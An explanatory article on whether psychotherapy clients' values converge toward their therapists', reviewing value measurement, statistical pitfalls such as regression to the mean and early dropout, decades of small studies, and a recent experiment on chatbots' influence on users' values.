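# Value convergence between therapists and clients, and whether chatbots change their users' values

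## What values are and how convergence is measured

Value convergence means that the values of a psychotherapy client and their therapist become more similar over time. Since the 1950s, researchers have reported that some clients' values move toward their therapist's during treatment, even when the therapist does not intend it. Many people now discuss personal troubles with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which raises the question of whether users' values also move toward those a chatbot expresses.

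Mira, an invented client aged 26, lives with her parents, gives them a third of her pay and looks after her younger brother most evenings. She enters therapy because she sleeps badly and cries at work. In the first session she says that a good daughter does not leave home. Eight months later she sleeps well, has rented a flat across town, and says that grown children owe their parents affection and some help but not their whole lives. Her therapist left home at eighteen and thinks of independence as part of growing up. The therapist never said so, but may have conveyed it by asking follow-up questions about some of Mira's remarks and not others. Mira might also have reached the same view with any other therapist, or without therapy.

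She could also have talked it through with a chatbot. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, took a dilemma much like hers from an online advice forum for an experiment on how chatbots affect values. In it, a 23-year-old pays half the household's rent, does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and has signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away. They point out that even a chatbot that recommends nothing selects which considerations to raise and how much attention to give each one. A therapist who avoids giving advice makes much the same choices.

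### Values, attitudes, moral judgments and symptoms

The most widely used account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. For example, people who value independence do so both at work and at home, become upset when something threatens it, and judge actions and policies by whether they further it. People also rank their values. Most care about both independence and family, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict. A value priority is the weight a person gives one value relative to the others at a given moment.

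In Schwartz's account, duty to family spans several values. He places "honoring parents and elders" under conformity, which means holding back from acts that would upset others or break their expectations, and "family security" under security. Helping relatives is closer to benevolence, and keeping up family customs is closer to tradition. So Mira's new view could come from a lower priority for conformity or a higher one for self-direction. Her priorities may also be unchanged. She may still put her parents' welfare first, and have concluded that she can't help them much if she is exhausted.

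An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as adult children living at home. Schwartz warns against inferring values from attitudes, because several values can lie behind the same answer. Someone who names free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant, but could also belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. *Basic Human Values* reports a survey that asked more than 35,000 Europeans how far they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Those who agreed more tended to give lower priority to tradition and conformity and higher priority to hedonism and universalism. A change in any of these four values could lead a person to agree, but so could meeting a gay neighbour, without any change in values.

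Moral judgments are even narrower. "It would be wrong for Mira to leave before her brother's exams" judges one act, and that judgment can change if the facts change, for instance if an aunt offers to take over. An experiment can therefore change people's moral judgments without changing their value priorities. Rahman and colleagues draw this distinction when they contrast their study with earlier work on chatbots and moral dilemmas.

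Symptoms also need to be measured separately from values because the two may change together. Mira, for example, sleeps better and also thinks differently about her parents. Arens, Christoffel and Stangier (2022), in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, gave 209 patients at a Frankfurt outpatient clinic a values questionnaire at the start of treatment and separately measured their depression and general distress. They compared the patients' values with those of 209 people from a national survey, matched for age and gender. The patients gave more weight to power and achievement and less to hedonism. On tradition and conformity, the values closest to Mira's case, the paper's text reports a stronger preference among patients, but its table of averages shows a weaker one. Patients answered on a computer and survey respondents in a face-to-face interview, which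 may explain part of the difference between the groups. Still, if illness goes with unusual priorities, recovery alone might shift them back, and researchers who measured only values would credit the therapist with the change.

### The questionnaires

Three instruments account for much of the measurement in this field. Their differences matter, because each one can register "change" where another would not.

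The oldest of these value scales is the Study of Values, or Allport-Vernon-Lindzey scale, which Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published in 1931 and later revised with Gardner Lindzey. It grew out of the German philosopher Eduard Spranger's idea that people fall into six types, each with its own ruling interest. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) lists these orientations as theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious, and explains that most people are a mix. Respondents choose between options that stand for different orientations, so the scores show only how strong each orientation is relative to the others.

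This scale may not measure values. Kilmann (1981), in *Toward a Unique/Useful Concept of Values for Interpersonal Behavior*, holds that a value is a view about what one ought to want, whereas the items of the Study of Values record what people prefer. Kilmann cites an earlier critic who thought the scale was closer to a test of preferences among objects, and another who called it a mixture of interests and values but the best test then available. So a client who takes up painting during therapy might well score higher on the aesthetic orientation, and if the therapist also likes art, the two would appear to have converged. Mira's change of mind about her parents, however, does not clearly fit any of the six orientations.

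Milton Rokeach's Value Survey is closer to what most people mean by values. Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. Respondents rank 18 "terminal" values (end states such as self-respect and pleasure), then 18 "instrumental" values (ways of behaving such as politeness and courage). Ranking forces people to make the trade-offs that values are supposed to settle, but it makes change harder to measure because no item can move alone. If Mira drops "obedient" from fifth place to twelfth, seven other items each move up a place, even though she may feel the same about them. Schwartz adds that Rokeach chose the items without a theory and left out important content, including tradition and power. A client could therefore become less traditional in therapy and still give much the same ranking.

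Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle based on whether their goals conflict, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. For example, seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others but fits well with seeking status. Evidence for this arrangement comes from samples in 67 countries. The circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it into four, ten or nineteen parts depending on how much detail they need.

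| Higher-order value | Basic values within it | Common thread |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action, new experience |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restraint, keeping things as they are |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | One's own success and standing |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of others, near and far |

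Hedonism, the tenth basic value, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Openness is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The circle can also be divided into values with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement) and values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). From what she says, Mira seems to have moved from the social side toward the personal side.

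The current questionnaire for this theory is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen narrow values, and respondents rate how much each person described is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One portrait for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents do not have to reflect on abstract nouns, and they are not told that values are the topic. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives an average reliability of .72 for the nineteen values, with a range of .48 to .84, and an average of .77 for the ten broader values. A reliability of 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. A reported change in one narrow value is therefore weaker evidence than a reported change in a broad group.

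### Centring scores on each person's own mean

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything. Suppose Mira rates the self-direction portraits 5 on average and the conformity portraits 3, and her mean over all 57 portraits is 4. Her brother gives the same portraits 4 and 2, with a mean of 3. Mira's raw scores are a point higher on both values, but both siblings rate self-direction two points above conformity. Researchers remove the difference in raw scores by subtracting each person's mean from their scores. Mira and her brother then both have +1 for self-direction and −1 for conformity.

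The reason for centring is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Whether Mira moves out depends on how much self-direction matters to her compared with conformity, and a general habit of ticking high numbers is no evidence of that. GESIS, a German social science institute, also recommends centring for the shorter 21-item version of the questionnaire whenever researchers compare the priorities of individuals or groups.

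Centring has two drawbacks for studying convergence. The first is that centred scores add up to roughly zero, so when one rises, the others must fall on average. A drop in Mira's centred conformity score may mean only that she now rates several other values higher.

The other drawback of centring is that the discarded mean may carry information. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) argues that people who rate every value low may care little about guiding principles in general, and presents evidence that the mean rating can be meaningful in its own right. This seems especially likely in therapy. A depressed client for whom nothing matters much might rate all the portraits low in January and higher in September, and centring would erase what is arguably the most important change. It is sensible to report both centred scores, which suit questions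 about priorities, and raw scores, which also show whether ratings rose or fell overall.

### How stable values are

Knowing how much values change without therapy helps in judging whether therapy has changed them. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for twelve years, using seven rounds of the same survey. They measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to each other on one value, for example whether those who cared most about security in 2008 still cared most in 2020. The correlation between the first and last rounds averaged .44, where 1 would mean that everybody kept their place. Profile stability is how far the order of values within one person stays the same, and its correlation over the twelve years averaged .61.

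Young adults changed most. Profile stability averaged .48 among Millennials, the youngest generation in the sample, and .64 among Baby-boomers. On self-direction, the value most at stake for Mira, the twelve-year correlation was .27 for Millennials and .57 for Baby-boomers. But the average change per year was small even among the young. The largest was a fall of roughly 0.05 of a point a year, on a seven-point scale, in how much Millennials valued stimulation. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports, from two long German panels, that values keep developing in adulthood but more slowly than earlier in life. Ordinary ageing would not shift a typical client's values by a whole scale point in eight months.

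In the Dutch data, the average correlation between value scores was about .54 for rounds one year apart and about .53 for rounds three years apart. If lasting change explained why these correlations fall short of 1, the three-year figure should be clearly lower. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from passing influences and the crudeness of the questionnaire. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) summarizes earlier work that found average retest correlations of .75 over six weeks and .56 over one to two years. This matters for measuring convergence because any single score is a fairly noisy measure of a person's values.

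Deliberate attempts to change values can move scores quickly. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to do this, most of them with university students. In one set of experiments, participants spent 30 minutes reading about the benefits of concern for others, ticking off kind acts they had performed, writing about one of them, and writing an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality. The importance participants gave to self-transcendence rose by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), and a further experiment still found an effect of 0.43 after four weeks. Both estimates are imprecise because the samples were small.

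These results show that half an hour can be enough to change the values people report, but it is hard to say how much more they show. Someone who has just written an essay praising benevolence may rate it highly because that is clearly expected, though this explains the four-week result less well. Students are also in the age group with the least settled values, and the tasks openly pushed them toward a chosen value, which therapists mostly try not to do. Russo and colleagues distinguish temporary change, which happens when a cue brings a value to mind, from long-term change, which is more likely when the cue comes gradually and repeatedly. Weekly therapy and daily chatbot use both fit the conditions for long-term change.

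### What counts as convergence

Researchers can measure convergence on a single value by subtracting the distance between client and therapist at the end of treatment from the distance at the start. A positive result means the two converged. With ten or nineteen values, researchers can average the distances or check whether the correlation between the two people's whole profiles rises. The same subtraction applies to chatbots, with the values the chatbot expresses in place of the therapist's.

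That is simple enough, but at least five other things look like convergence or produce it without any influence on the client.

Value similarity is how close two people's values are at one point in time. According to the review *Values in Psychotherapy*, good outcomes are associated with patients and therapists having similar, but not identical, values. This association does not show whether either person's values changed. The initial distance between their values also limits how much they can converge, and a pair who start with the same score cannot converge at all.

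**Regression to the mean** is the tendency of people with an extreme score on a noisy measure to score closer to average the next time, because part of what made the first score extreme was temporary. Say the average for self-direction is 3.5 and Mira scores 2 at intake. With the retest correlation of .56, and the same spread of scores on both occasions, her expected score a year later is 3.5 − 0.56 × 1.5, or about 2.7, without any treatment. If her therapist scores 4, the distance between them has shrunk from 2 to 1.3, closing a third of the gap. With the six-week correlation of .75, her expected score is about 2.4. Clients often begin therapy in a crisis, when temporary influences are probably strongest, and pairs who start far apart are most likely to include an extreme score. So chance alone would make the most dissimilar pairs appear to converge most.

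A client can move closer to her therapist's values by moving toward a norm that therapists share. If most therapists value self-direction, a client who comes to value it more will move closer to nearly all of them, including her own. The cause might be therapy in general, recovery from illness, or a cultural change that has already affected therapists.

**Movement by the therapist.** Mira might stay at 3 while her therapist moves from 5 to 4. The distance falls from 2 to 1, which counts as convergence under the definition, but nobody has influenced Mira. A study that measures therapists only once cannot detect this. Therapists' answers are presumably as noisy as other people's, so we should expect some apparent movement even when their values haven't changed.

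**A change in how the client uses the scale.** Suppose a client's ratings all rise by one point as her mood lifts. If the therapist's raw scores were already higher, the client's scores move closer to them on every value, even though her priorities haven't changed. Centring each person's ratings on their own average removes this problem. It does not help when the client starts to read an item differently. Mira, for instance, took "never to annoy anyone" as kindness in January and as timidity in September.

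### Two worked examples

Comparing each client with a therapist who did not treat them solves much of this problem. The researcher calculates how much closer the client came to their own therapist and subtracts how much closer they came to the other therapist, which leaves the convergence specific to the pair. In the examples below, ratings run from 1 to 6, neither therapist's ratings change, and everyone has the same mean rating throughout, so centring would not change the distances.

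| | Client | Own therapist | Distance to own therapist | Comparison therapist | Distance to comparison therapist | Specific to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Example B | 2 → 4 | 5 | 3 → 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

In example A, the client halves the distance to their own therapist, but also to a therapist they never met, so the numbers don't tie the movement to this particular therapist. The therapist may still have had an effect. Both therapists stand at 4, so if each would have drawn the client upward equally, the comparison could not reveal it. Re-pairing can detect a particular therapist's influence only when the therapists' values differ.

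In example B, the client's distance to their own therapist falls by 2 and their distance to the comparison therapist falls by 1, so half the movement is specific to the pair. This is because the client continued past 3.5 toward 5, whereas a client moving toward a norm around 3.5 would have stopped there.

The answer depends on which therapist is used for comparison. If that therapist had been at 4.5, the distance would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.5, a drop of 2, and the pair-specific part would have been zero for the same client. A single comparison therapist is therefore not enough, and it is better to pair each client on paper with every other therapist in the study and average the results.

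### A design that would establish convergence

A convincing study would measure the values of both client and therapist several times, ideally more than once before treatment starts, to reveal noise, regression to the mean, and any change in the therapist. It would include the re-paired comparison and assign clients to therapists at random. Random assignment is needed even with re-pairing, because people otherwise choose their therapists. If Mira was already drifting away from her parents' expectations, she may have picked a therapist who seemed likely to approve. Her values would then have moved toward that therapist's in particular, even though the therapist did not cause the change.

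Researchers can measure both therapist and patient repeatedly. In *Patient-Therapist Expectancy Convergence and Outcome in Naturalistic Psychotherapy*, Gaines, Constantino and colleagues (2022) had both members of 154 patient-therapist pairs repeatedly rate how much they expected treatment to help. The researchers predicted that their ratings would grow closer but found no sign of it. Expectations are not values, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who talk every week necessarily come to think alike.

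Random assignment is much easier with chatbots. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 200 American adults to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text on the same dilemma. They measured participants' value priorities before, just after, and one task later, using a different third of the PVQ-RR each time so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. To test whether the advice people wrote afterwards drew on their own conversation, they compared it with the chatbot's messages in that conversation and with the same model's messages to another participant who had discussed the same dilemma.

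Re-pairing conversations isolates what was particular to one exchange. It would miss a chatbot's influence if the chatbot nudged all its users the same way, just as example A misses an influence that both therapists share. Comparing users with a group that did not talk to a chatbot, such as the reading group, can reveal this common shift. In therapy research, the equivalent is a group of clients on a waiting list, whose values researchers measure on the same dates as those of clients in treatment.

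## What studies of therapists and clients found

None of the studies below has every feature of that design. Most are small, and nearly all the direct tests of value convergence date from before 1995.

### Rosenthal's twelve patients

The usual starting point is a 1955 study by Rosenthal. Twelve patients sorted statements about sex, aggression and authority by how much they agreed with each, at the start and end of treatment. Their therapists sorted the same statements. The patients who improved moved toward their therapists on some of these moral values, while those who did not improve tended to move away. Scores on the Allport-Vernon-Lindzey scale, which Rosenthal also used, showed no such pattern.

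The difference between the results on the two instruments may reflect what patients discuss in therapy. People in treatment for anxiety or guilt are likely to talk about anger, sex and whether they have to obey their parents. They are much less likely to talk about whether art matters more than commerce, so a therapist has fewer chances to influence their views on it. But with twelve patients and two instruments, one could also have shown a pattern by chance.

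Even if the pattern is real, it could arise without any influence from the therapist. A depressed patient may believe that any anger toward a parent is wicked. If the depression lifts, that belief may soften into one that most people, probably including the therapist, would accept. A patient who gets worse may become harsher and end up further from the therapist's views. Improved patients would then converge with the therapist and unimproved patients would diverge, as Rosenthal reported, whatever the therapist's values were.

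Later summaries omitted some of this detail. In *Completed Psychotherapies*, a doctoral thesis on the values that therapists voice, Bondy (1969) describes Rosenthal's successful clients as having a value structure closer to their therapist's than less successful clients had. Bondy leaves out the negative result on the Allport-Vernon-Lindzey scale and presents a finding about change as one about similarity, which is much easier to explain without the therapist's influence.

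### The client's own therapist, or therapists in general

By 1970 there were about a dozen studies of whether patients come to resemble their therapists. Melnick (1970), in *Patient Therapist Identification in Relation to Both Patient and Therapist Variables*, lists nine in which they did. Eight studies also looked at improvement, and in six of them patients who became more similar to their therapists tended to improve more. Only four of the dozen measured values or interests. The rest measured personality traits, ideals, needs or behaviour, so the count is weaker evidence about values than it seems.

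The studies also measured similarity in two ways. In some, the patient and the therapist each described themselves. In others, the patient filled in the questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once for how they saw the therapist. The second method measures how similar patients think they are to their therapist. For example, a patient could come to think that she and her therapist agree about family duty when the therapist has never mentioned it and privately disagrees.

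Farson (1961) tried to rule out recovery as the explanation. Clients and therapists at a college counselling centre each sorted 100 statements about themselves. Many of the statements concerned adjustment, so a client who simply got better would come to resemble any reasonably well-adjusted person, including the therapist. Farson therefore took each client's similarity to their own therapist and subtracted the client's average similarity to the other therapists in the study. This is the re-paired comparison from the worked examples above.

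Clients were significantly more like the therapists at the end of treatment, but no more like their own therapist than like therapists in general.

Melnick objects that the subtraction removed too much. Farson's therapists were client-centred, meaning they followed Carl Rogers's approach and avoided directing the client. Two other studies had found that therapists of this type sort such statements very similarly, even after the researchers removed items about adjustment. If all the therapists in a clinic hold much the same values, the subtraction leaves only their individual quirks, which a client is unlikely to pick up.

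Farson's result fits a client who moves toward what therapists as a group regard as normal, whether because of therapy or because of recovery. The comparison is limited in what it can detect, but that limit doesn't support the claim that clients adopt the values of their own therapist in particular.

Ewing (1954) held adjustment constant in another way, which Melnick thinks worked better. Clients rated themselves and their therapist before and after treatment. Ewing compared the improved clients' final self-ratings with their two ratings of the therapist and found them closer to the later one. Melnick concludes that these clients saw themselves as more similar to the therapist they had come to know than to their first impression of the therapist.

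This comparison holds the client's adjustment constant, but only the client's rating of the therapist can differ, because the client's self-rating is the same in both halves. Ewing found that the client's picture of the therapist had moved toward the client's self-rating. People who like someone often assume that the other person shares their outlook, and that would be enough to produce this result.

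Landfield and Nawas (1964) expressed the therapist's ideal, the kind of person the therapist thinks one should be, in the terms that the client uses to describe people. Clients who improved had come to describe themselves in ways closer to that ideal. This measure comes closer to values than a list of traits does. But therapists' ideals probably overlap a great deal. Few therapists would include "tense" or "helpless", so a client who becomes calmer and more capable will move toward almost any therapist's ideal.

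Melnick's own study shows the same difficulty. It used 18 cases from a university counselling centre, all lasting at least twelve sessions. Before and after treatment, patients rated themselves, their ideal self and their therapist, and took the MMPI, a long personality and symptom questionnaire. Patients whose self-ratings moved closer to their ratings of the therapist improved more on the ten MMPI scales combined. Only two of the scales showed the link individually, and those two were the best measures of general maladjustment.

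The result for the ideal self is more telling, because the person someone wants to be is closer to their values than the person they think they are. The link with improvement almost disappeared there, with only one scale in ten reaching significance, which Melnick attributes to chance. A patient who begins treatment with a low opinion of themselves and a high opinion of the therapist will close the gap between the two simply by recovering some self-respect, without changing what they think matters. Consistent with this, the patients who moved most had started out more depressed and anxious, with lower self-esteem, and they saw their therapist as more powerful. How much patients moved was unrelated to independent judges' ratings of the therapists' warmth, empathy and genuineness, or to how favourably the patient regarded the therapist.

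### Similar pairs and clients who leave early

Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer (1967) made the same kind of comparison as Farson but found more support for convergence. According to Bondy, therapists and their own patients had more similar values than randomly paired therapists and patients. The patients rated as most improved were also closer to their therapists in values than less improved patients were. This is the best evidence from the period that clients' values converge with those of their own therapists in particular.

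The result, as Bondy reports it, is about how close the pairs' values were, not how much anyone's values had changed. Pairs can be close because the client changed, because clinics match clients to suitable therapists, or because clients who don't fit have already left.

There is some evidence that clients are more likely to stop therapy early if their values differ from those of their therapist or interviewer. Shotland reports this pattern in *Client Attrition During Psychotherapy as It Relates to the Value Structure*, which had 19 men and 18 women rank Rokeach's values right after their first interview at a counselling centre. Therapists and interviewers completed the survey too. Bondy reports a similar pattern from his own earlier study with the same survey. Clients who stayed for three hours or more ranked the instrumental values (ways of behaving, such as politeness) somewhat as the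 counsellors did. Among those who left before the third interview, the correlation with the counsellors' rankings was not significant.

Bondy suggests that counsellors may communicate their values very early in treatment. Early departure by clients whose values differ from their therapist's explains the pattern at least as well. Suppose ten clients begin therapy, five with values at a distance of 1 from their therapist's and five at a distance of 3, for an average of 2. If four of the distant clients leave within a month, the average distance among the remaining six is (5 × 1 + 3) ÷ 6, or about 1.3. A researcher who first measures values then will find clients and therapists unusually close, although nobody's values have changed. Early departure can also distort studies of change if the clients who leave are those whose values were moving away from their therapist's.

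Clients whose values differ from their therapist's may leave partly because they feel less understood. Macmillan's *Culture and Values in Psychotherapy*, part of an introductory psychology textbook, describes an experiment in which Asian-American clients saw counsellors who did or did not share their cultural values. Those with a matching counsellor perceived more empathy and felt a stronger alliance. If Mira had met a therapist who treated her wish to stay near her parents as a symptom, she might not have come back, and would then be missing from any study of people who completed treatment.

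Kessel and McBrearty (1967), in *Values and Psychotherapy*, treat some similarity as necessary for a therapist to attract, understand and influence a patient. But a client who already agrees with the therapist on everything can't move any closer to the therapist's values. Together these points suggest that therapists would have most influence on clients whose values are moderately similar to their own, and some results are consistent with this. Cook (1966) found that clients gave more positive evaluations when they and their counsellor were moderately similar. Kelly and Strupp (1992) later reported the best outcomes in pairs with moderately similar values, which agrees with the conclusion of *Values in Psychotherapy* that similar values help but identical ones don't. The support isn't solid, because Bondy notes that Lichtenstein tried and failed to replicate a related finding by Carson and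 Heine (1962), that moderate similarity of personality was best, four years after it was published.

Overall similarity may also be too blunt a measure. Two 1985 studies examined values separately, an approach that one of them, by Arizmendi and colleagues, called microscopic. The other, Cheloha's *The Relationship Between Client-Therapist Mental Health Value Similarity And Psychotherapy Outcome*, measured what 60 outpatients and their 28 therapists regarded as signs of good or poor mental health, using eight scales that included self-acceptance, achievement, religion and interpersonal relations. The patients then had about eleven sessions on average. Improvement was associated with initial similarity on some scales and initial dissimilarity on others.

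This pattern is plausible. A client who thinks it healthy to hide all feelings might gain from a therapist who disagrees, and a devout client might do better with one who shares their faith. But eight scales and several outcome measures give dozens of possible correlations, and some will look meaningful by chance. The pattern remains tentative unless a new sample shows it on the same scales. The study also measured values only before therapy, so it cannot show whether they converged.

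### What small studies can detect

In the 1970s Beutler, Jobe and colleagues treated therapy as a form of persuasion, in which the initial difference between a client's values and the therapist's should help predict how much the client's values change. One of their studies followed 34 patients in group therapy over three months, and another examined 13 therapist-client pairs.

In group therapy, it is harder to tell whether the therapist changed a patient's values, because the patient spends much of the hour listening to other patients, who might have caused the change. If the group's members grow more alike, many will also end up closer to a therapist whose views are near the middle of the group's. Members also share whatever happens in their group, so 34 group patients provide less evidence than 34 patients treated separately would.

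The small samples are also a problem. For several of these sample sizes, the table below gives the smallest correlation that would be significant at the usual 5% level and the approximate chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, a respectable size for a link between value change and improvement. Both columns treat clients as independent of one another, which overstates the group study's ability to detect a correlation.

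| Study | Clients or pairs | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | 12 | .58 | 15% |
| Beutler, Jobe and colleagues (pairs) | 13 | .55 | 16% |
| Melnick | 18 | .47 | 22% |
| Beutler, Jobe and colleagues (groups) | 34 | .34 | 41% |
| Cheloha | 60 | .25 | 65% |

A study of Rosenthal's size would miss a true correlation of .30 about five times in six. To be significant, its estimate would have to be at least .58, nearly twice the true value. The positive results in this literature are therefore likely to overstate the link, and the negative ones are weak evidence against it. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so some small studies that found nothing were probably never published.

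### Kelly's review and the therapist's judgment

In 1990 Kelly reviewed the research on values in psychotherapy and concluded that convergence occurs. It tends to be greater when client and therapist start with values further apart. Convergence was associated with therapists' ratings of improvement, but not with clients' ratings or a standard measure of symptoms.

Persuasion could explain the link between starting distance and convergence, but so could regression to the mean and the limited room that similar pairs have to converge. To show influence, researchers would need to find that distant clients moved further than these two effects predict, for example further than people with equally extreme values on a waiting list.

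The split between the therapist's rating and the other two measures is the most important result in the review. It has several possible explanations with quite different implications.

Therapists may take a client's agreement with their own values as a sign of health. Mira's therapist, who left home at eighteen, hears her say that grown children do not owe their parents their whole lives, and concludes that she is growing up. A therapist from a family in which three generations share a house might notice that she sleeps better, record a moderate improvement and worry a little about her brother. Mira's condition is the same in both cases. If therapists generally judge this way, convergence will correlate with their ratings of improvement even when it does not help clients.

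Another possibility is that therapists notice real gains that the other measures miss. A symptom questionnaire that covers sleep, mood and worry may not show that a client has stopped lying to her parents or can now refuse a request without feeling sick. Clients may miss such gains too, for instance if they have forgotten how things were at the start. If so, therapists' ratings are the best of the three measures, and convergence is associated with improvement that matters.

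Alternatively, therapists may broadly agree about what a healthy outlook is. Clients who move toward that outlook would then become more like their own therapist and get a better rating, but nearly any other therapist would also have rated them better. This explanation fits Farson's finding that clients came to resemble therapists in general. It doesn't show whether the shared outlook is healthier or just what therapists tend to believe.

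Chance could also explain some of the split. With 30 patients, a correlation of .45 between convergence and the therapist's rating is significant, while a correlation of .25 with the patient's rating is not. But the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance. To show that convergence correlates with one rating and not the other, a study has to test the difference directly, which takes far more patients than most of these studies had.

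A fairly simple study could separate some of these explanations. Other clinicians would watch recordings of a client's first and last sessions and rate the improvement, without knowing the values of the client's therapist. If agreement sways therapists' judgment, convergence should predict the therapist's own rating much better than the rating by a clinician with different values. If therapists share an ideal, convergence should predict both ratings about equally. Showing that clients are better off would still take a measure that doesn't depend on clinicians' opinions, such as whether the client is back at work.

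Melnick's study may not be a real exception to Kelly's conclusion. It did find a link with a standard questionnaire, the MMPI, but the patients supplied the ratings of themselves, the ratings of the therapist and the MMPI answers. A patient who felt better at the end would score better on all three. Kelly's pattern could have a related cause, since therapists supply both the rating of improvement and half of the data on convergence. Links between convergence and improvement are more credible when different people provide the two measurements.

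Hamblin and colleagues (1993) studied the same question in patients in group cognitive therapy. More recently, *Developing Value-Orientations in Family Therapy Trainees* summarizes earlier research as showing that a client's responsiveness to the therapist's values influences symptoms such as depression. "Influences" is a strong word, because researchers cannot assign clients to be responsive or unresponsive, and a client whose depression lifts early may become more open to the therapist as a result.

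Cognitive therapy raises a further problem because it works by getting clients to question beliefs that make them miserable. A cognitive therapist would ask Mira to examine a belief like "I must never upset my mother." If she gives it up, her conformity score may well fall, which would probably bring her closer to her therapist, who presumably doesn't hold that belief. Convergence would then partly reflect whether the treatment had its intended effect. It would be unsurprising if such convergence accompanied recovery from depression, and it would be little evidence about values that the treatment does not target.

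### The textbook version and research since 2000

The Macmillan textbook presents it as settled fact that clients tend to adopt their therapists' values, and gives this as the reason some psychologists think therapists should disclose their values to clients. Its source for this claim is a 1996 review by Worthington and colleagues of research on religion in psychotherapy. The same passage cites Kelly's review, but only for the point that therapists may differ from one another and from their clients.

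The claim that clients tend to adopt their therapists' values is stronger than the evidence supports. "Tend to" suggests that most clients do this, but the studies mostly report averages and correlations, which can be positive when a minority of clients move a long way toward their therapists' values and the rest hardly move. In Rosenthal's study, patients who did not improve tended to move away from those values. "Adopt" suggests that clients take on values particular to their own therapist, but Farson's study, the only early one to check for this with measurements before and after treatment, did not find it. "Their therapists' values" suggests the whole set, but Rosenthal found movement on certain moral values and none on the broader scale. It would be more accurate to say that clients who improve often come to share more of the views that therapists commonly hold, which gives weaker support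 to the case for disclosure.

Culture is one reason therapists might hold many views in common. According to the textbook, most therapists in North America, Europe and Australia reflect the individualism of their culture, which often puts personal desires first, and immigrants from Asian countries may have trouble with therapies that require them to think only of their own well-being. If so, we should expect a client of almost any therapist in those places to move in the same direction as Mira.

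Since 2000, researchers have seldom tested value convergence directly by measuring both the client's and the therapist's values before and after treatment. The main studies that did so are more than thirty years old. Researchers have continued to study convergence, but mostly in things other than values.

Much of the research concerns the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Crameri and Schulthess report on 237 patients treated by 68 therapists using ten kinds of therapy. Therapists whose ratings of the alliance moved closer to their patients' ratings over time had successful treatments more often. Because the therapists were the ones who adapted, this finding is a reason to be wary of the older studies of values that assumed the client is the one who changes.

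Gaines and colleagues studied something closer to values, since an expectation is at least a belief. They found no convergence in expectations across 154 pairs. They estimated the average rate of convergence at 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03, so the study was precise enough to detect a sizeable effect. Pairs who did converge had no better results than pairs who did not, but patients who were optimistic early in treatment tended to have better results. Gaines and colleagues also note that earlier work had found convergence in ratings of the alliance, but that nobody had examined convergence of beliefs in the same way. The value studies of the 1950s to the 1990s had examined something very similar, though mostly with two measurements per person instead of repeated ones.

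Values might follow the same pattern as ratings of the alliance or as expectations of treatment. Therapist and client build the alliance together and can see each other's reactions to it every week, while a client's expectations and most of their values are more private. However, therapists talk with clients about how to live far more than about the odds that treatment will work. The two newer studies don't show which pattern values follow, but they do show that weekly conversation brings people together on some things and not on others.

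### How often, how far, which values and why

None of these studies gives a usable figure for the share of clients who converge, which could be a quarter or three quarters. Nine of about a dozen studies were positive, but that count does not show how many clients converged, and most of those studies did not measure values. It is reasonable to say that convergence happens in some clients, more often in those whom therapists regard as improved.

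The size of the change is also unclear. Rosenthal's patients sorted statements, Landfield and Nawas used each client's own vocabulary, and other researchers used rankings or interest scales, so their results have no common unit. They also cannot be compared with the yearly changes of a few hundredths of a point that Leijen and colleagues found in ordinary Dutch adults. A client who moved half a point on a modern scale in eight months would be changing many times faster than those adults, but nobody has shown that therapy clients change that quickly.

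The best guess is that the values that change in therapy are the moral views that come up in treatment, such as those about anger, sex and authority. The evidence for this comes mostly from Rosenthal's twelve patients. The 1985 studies support it indirectly, since they found that different values were related to improvement in different ways, but those results concerned how similar clients' values were to their therapists', not whether they changed. Nearly all of this research was done before Schwartz's questionnaires were available, so there is no direct evidence on whether clients in therapy shift from conformity to self-direction, the change that Mira seems to have made and that worries critics of individualistic therapy.

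The evidence is weakest on what causes the convergence. Without random assignment and a waiting-list group, most of the findings could arise simply because clients recover, because clients unlike their therapists leave early, or because clients generally move toward what therapists consider healthy. Welkowitz and colleagues found that patients resemble their own therapists more than they resemble other patients' therapists. This is the main evidence for a more personal influence, but the similarity may have been there from the first session.

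## How therapists influence values without setting out to

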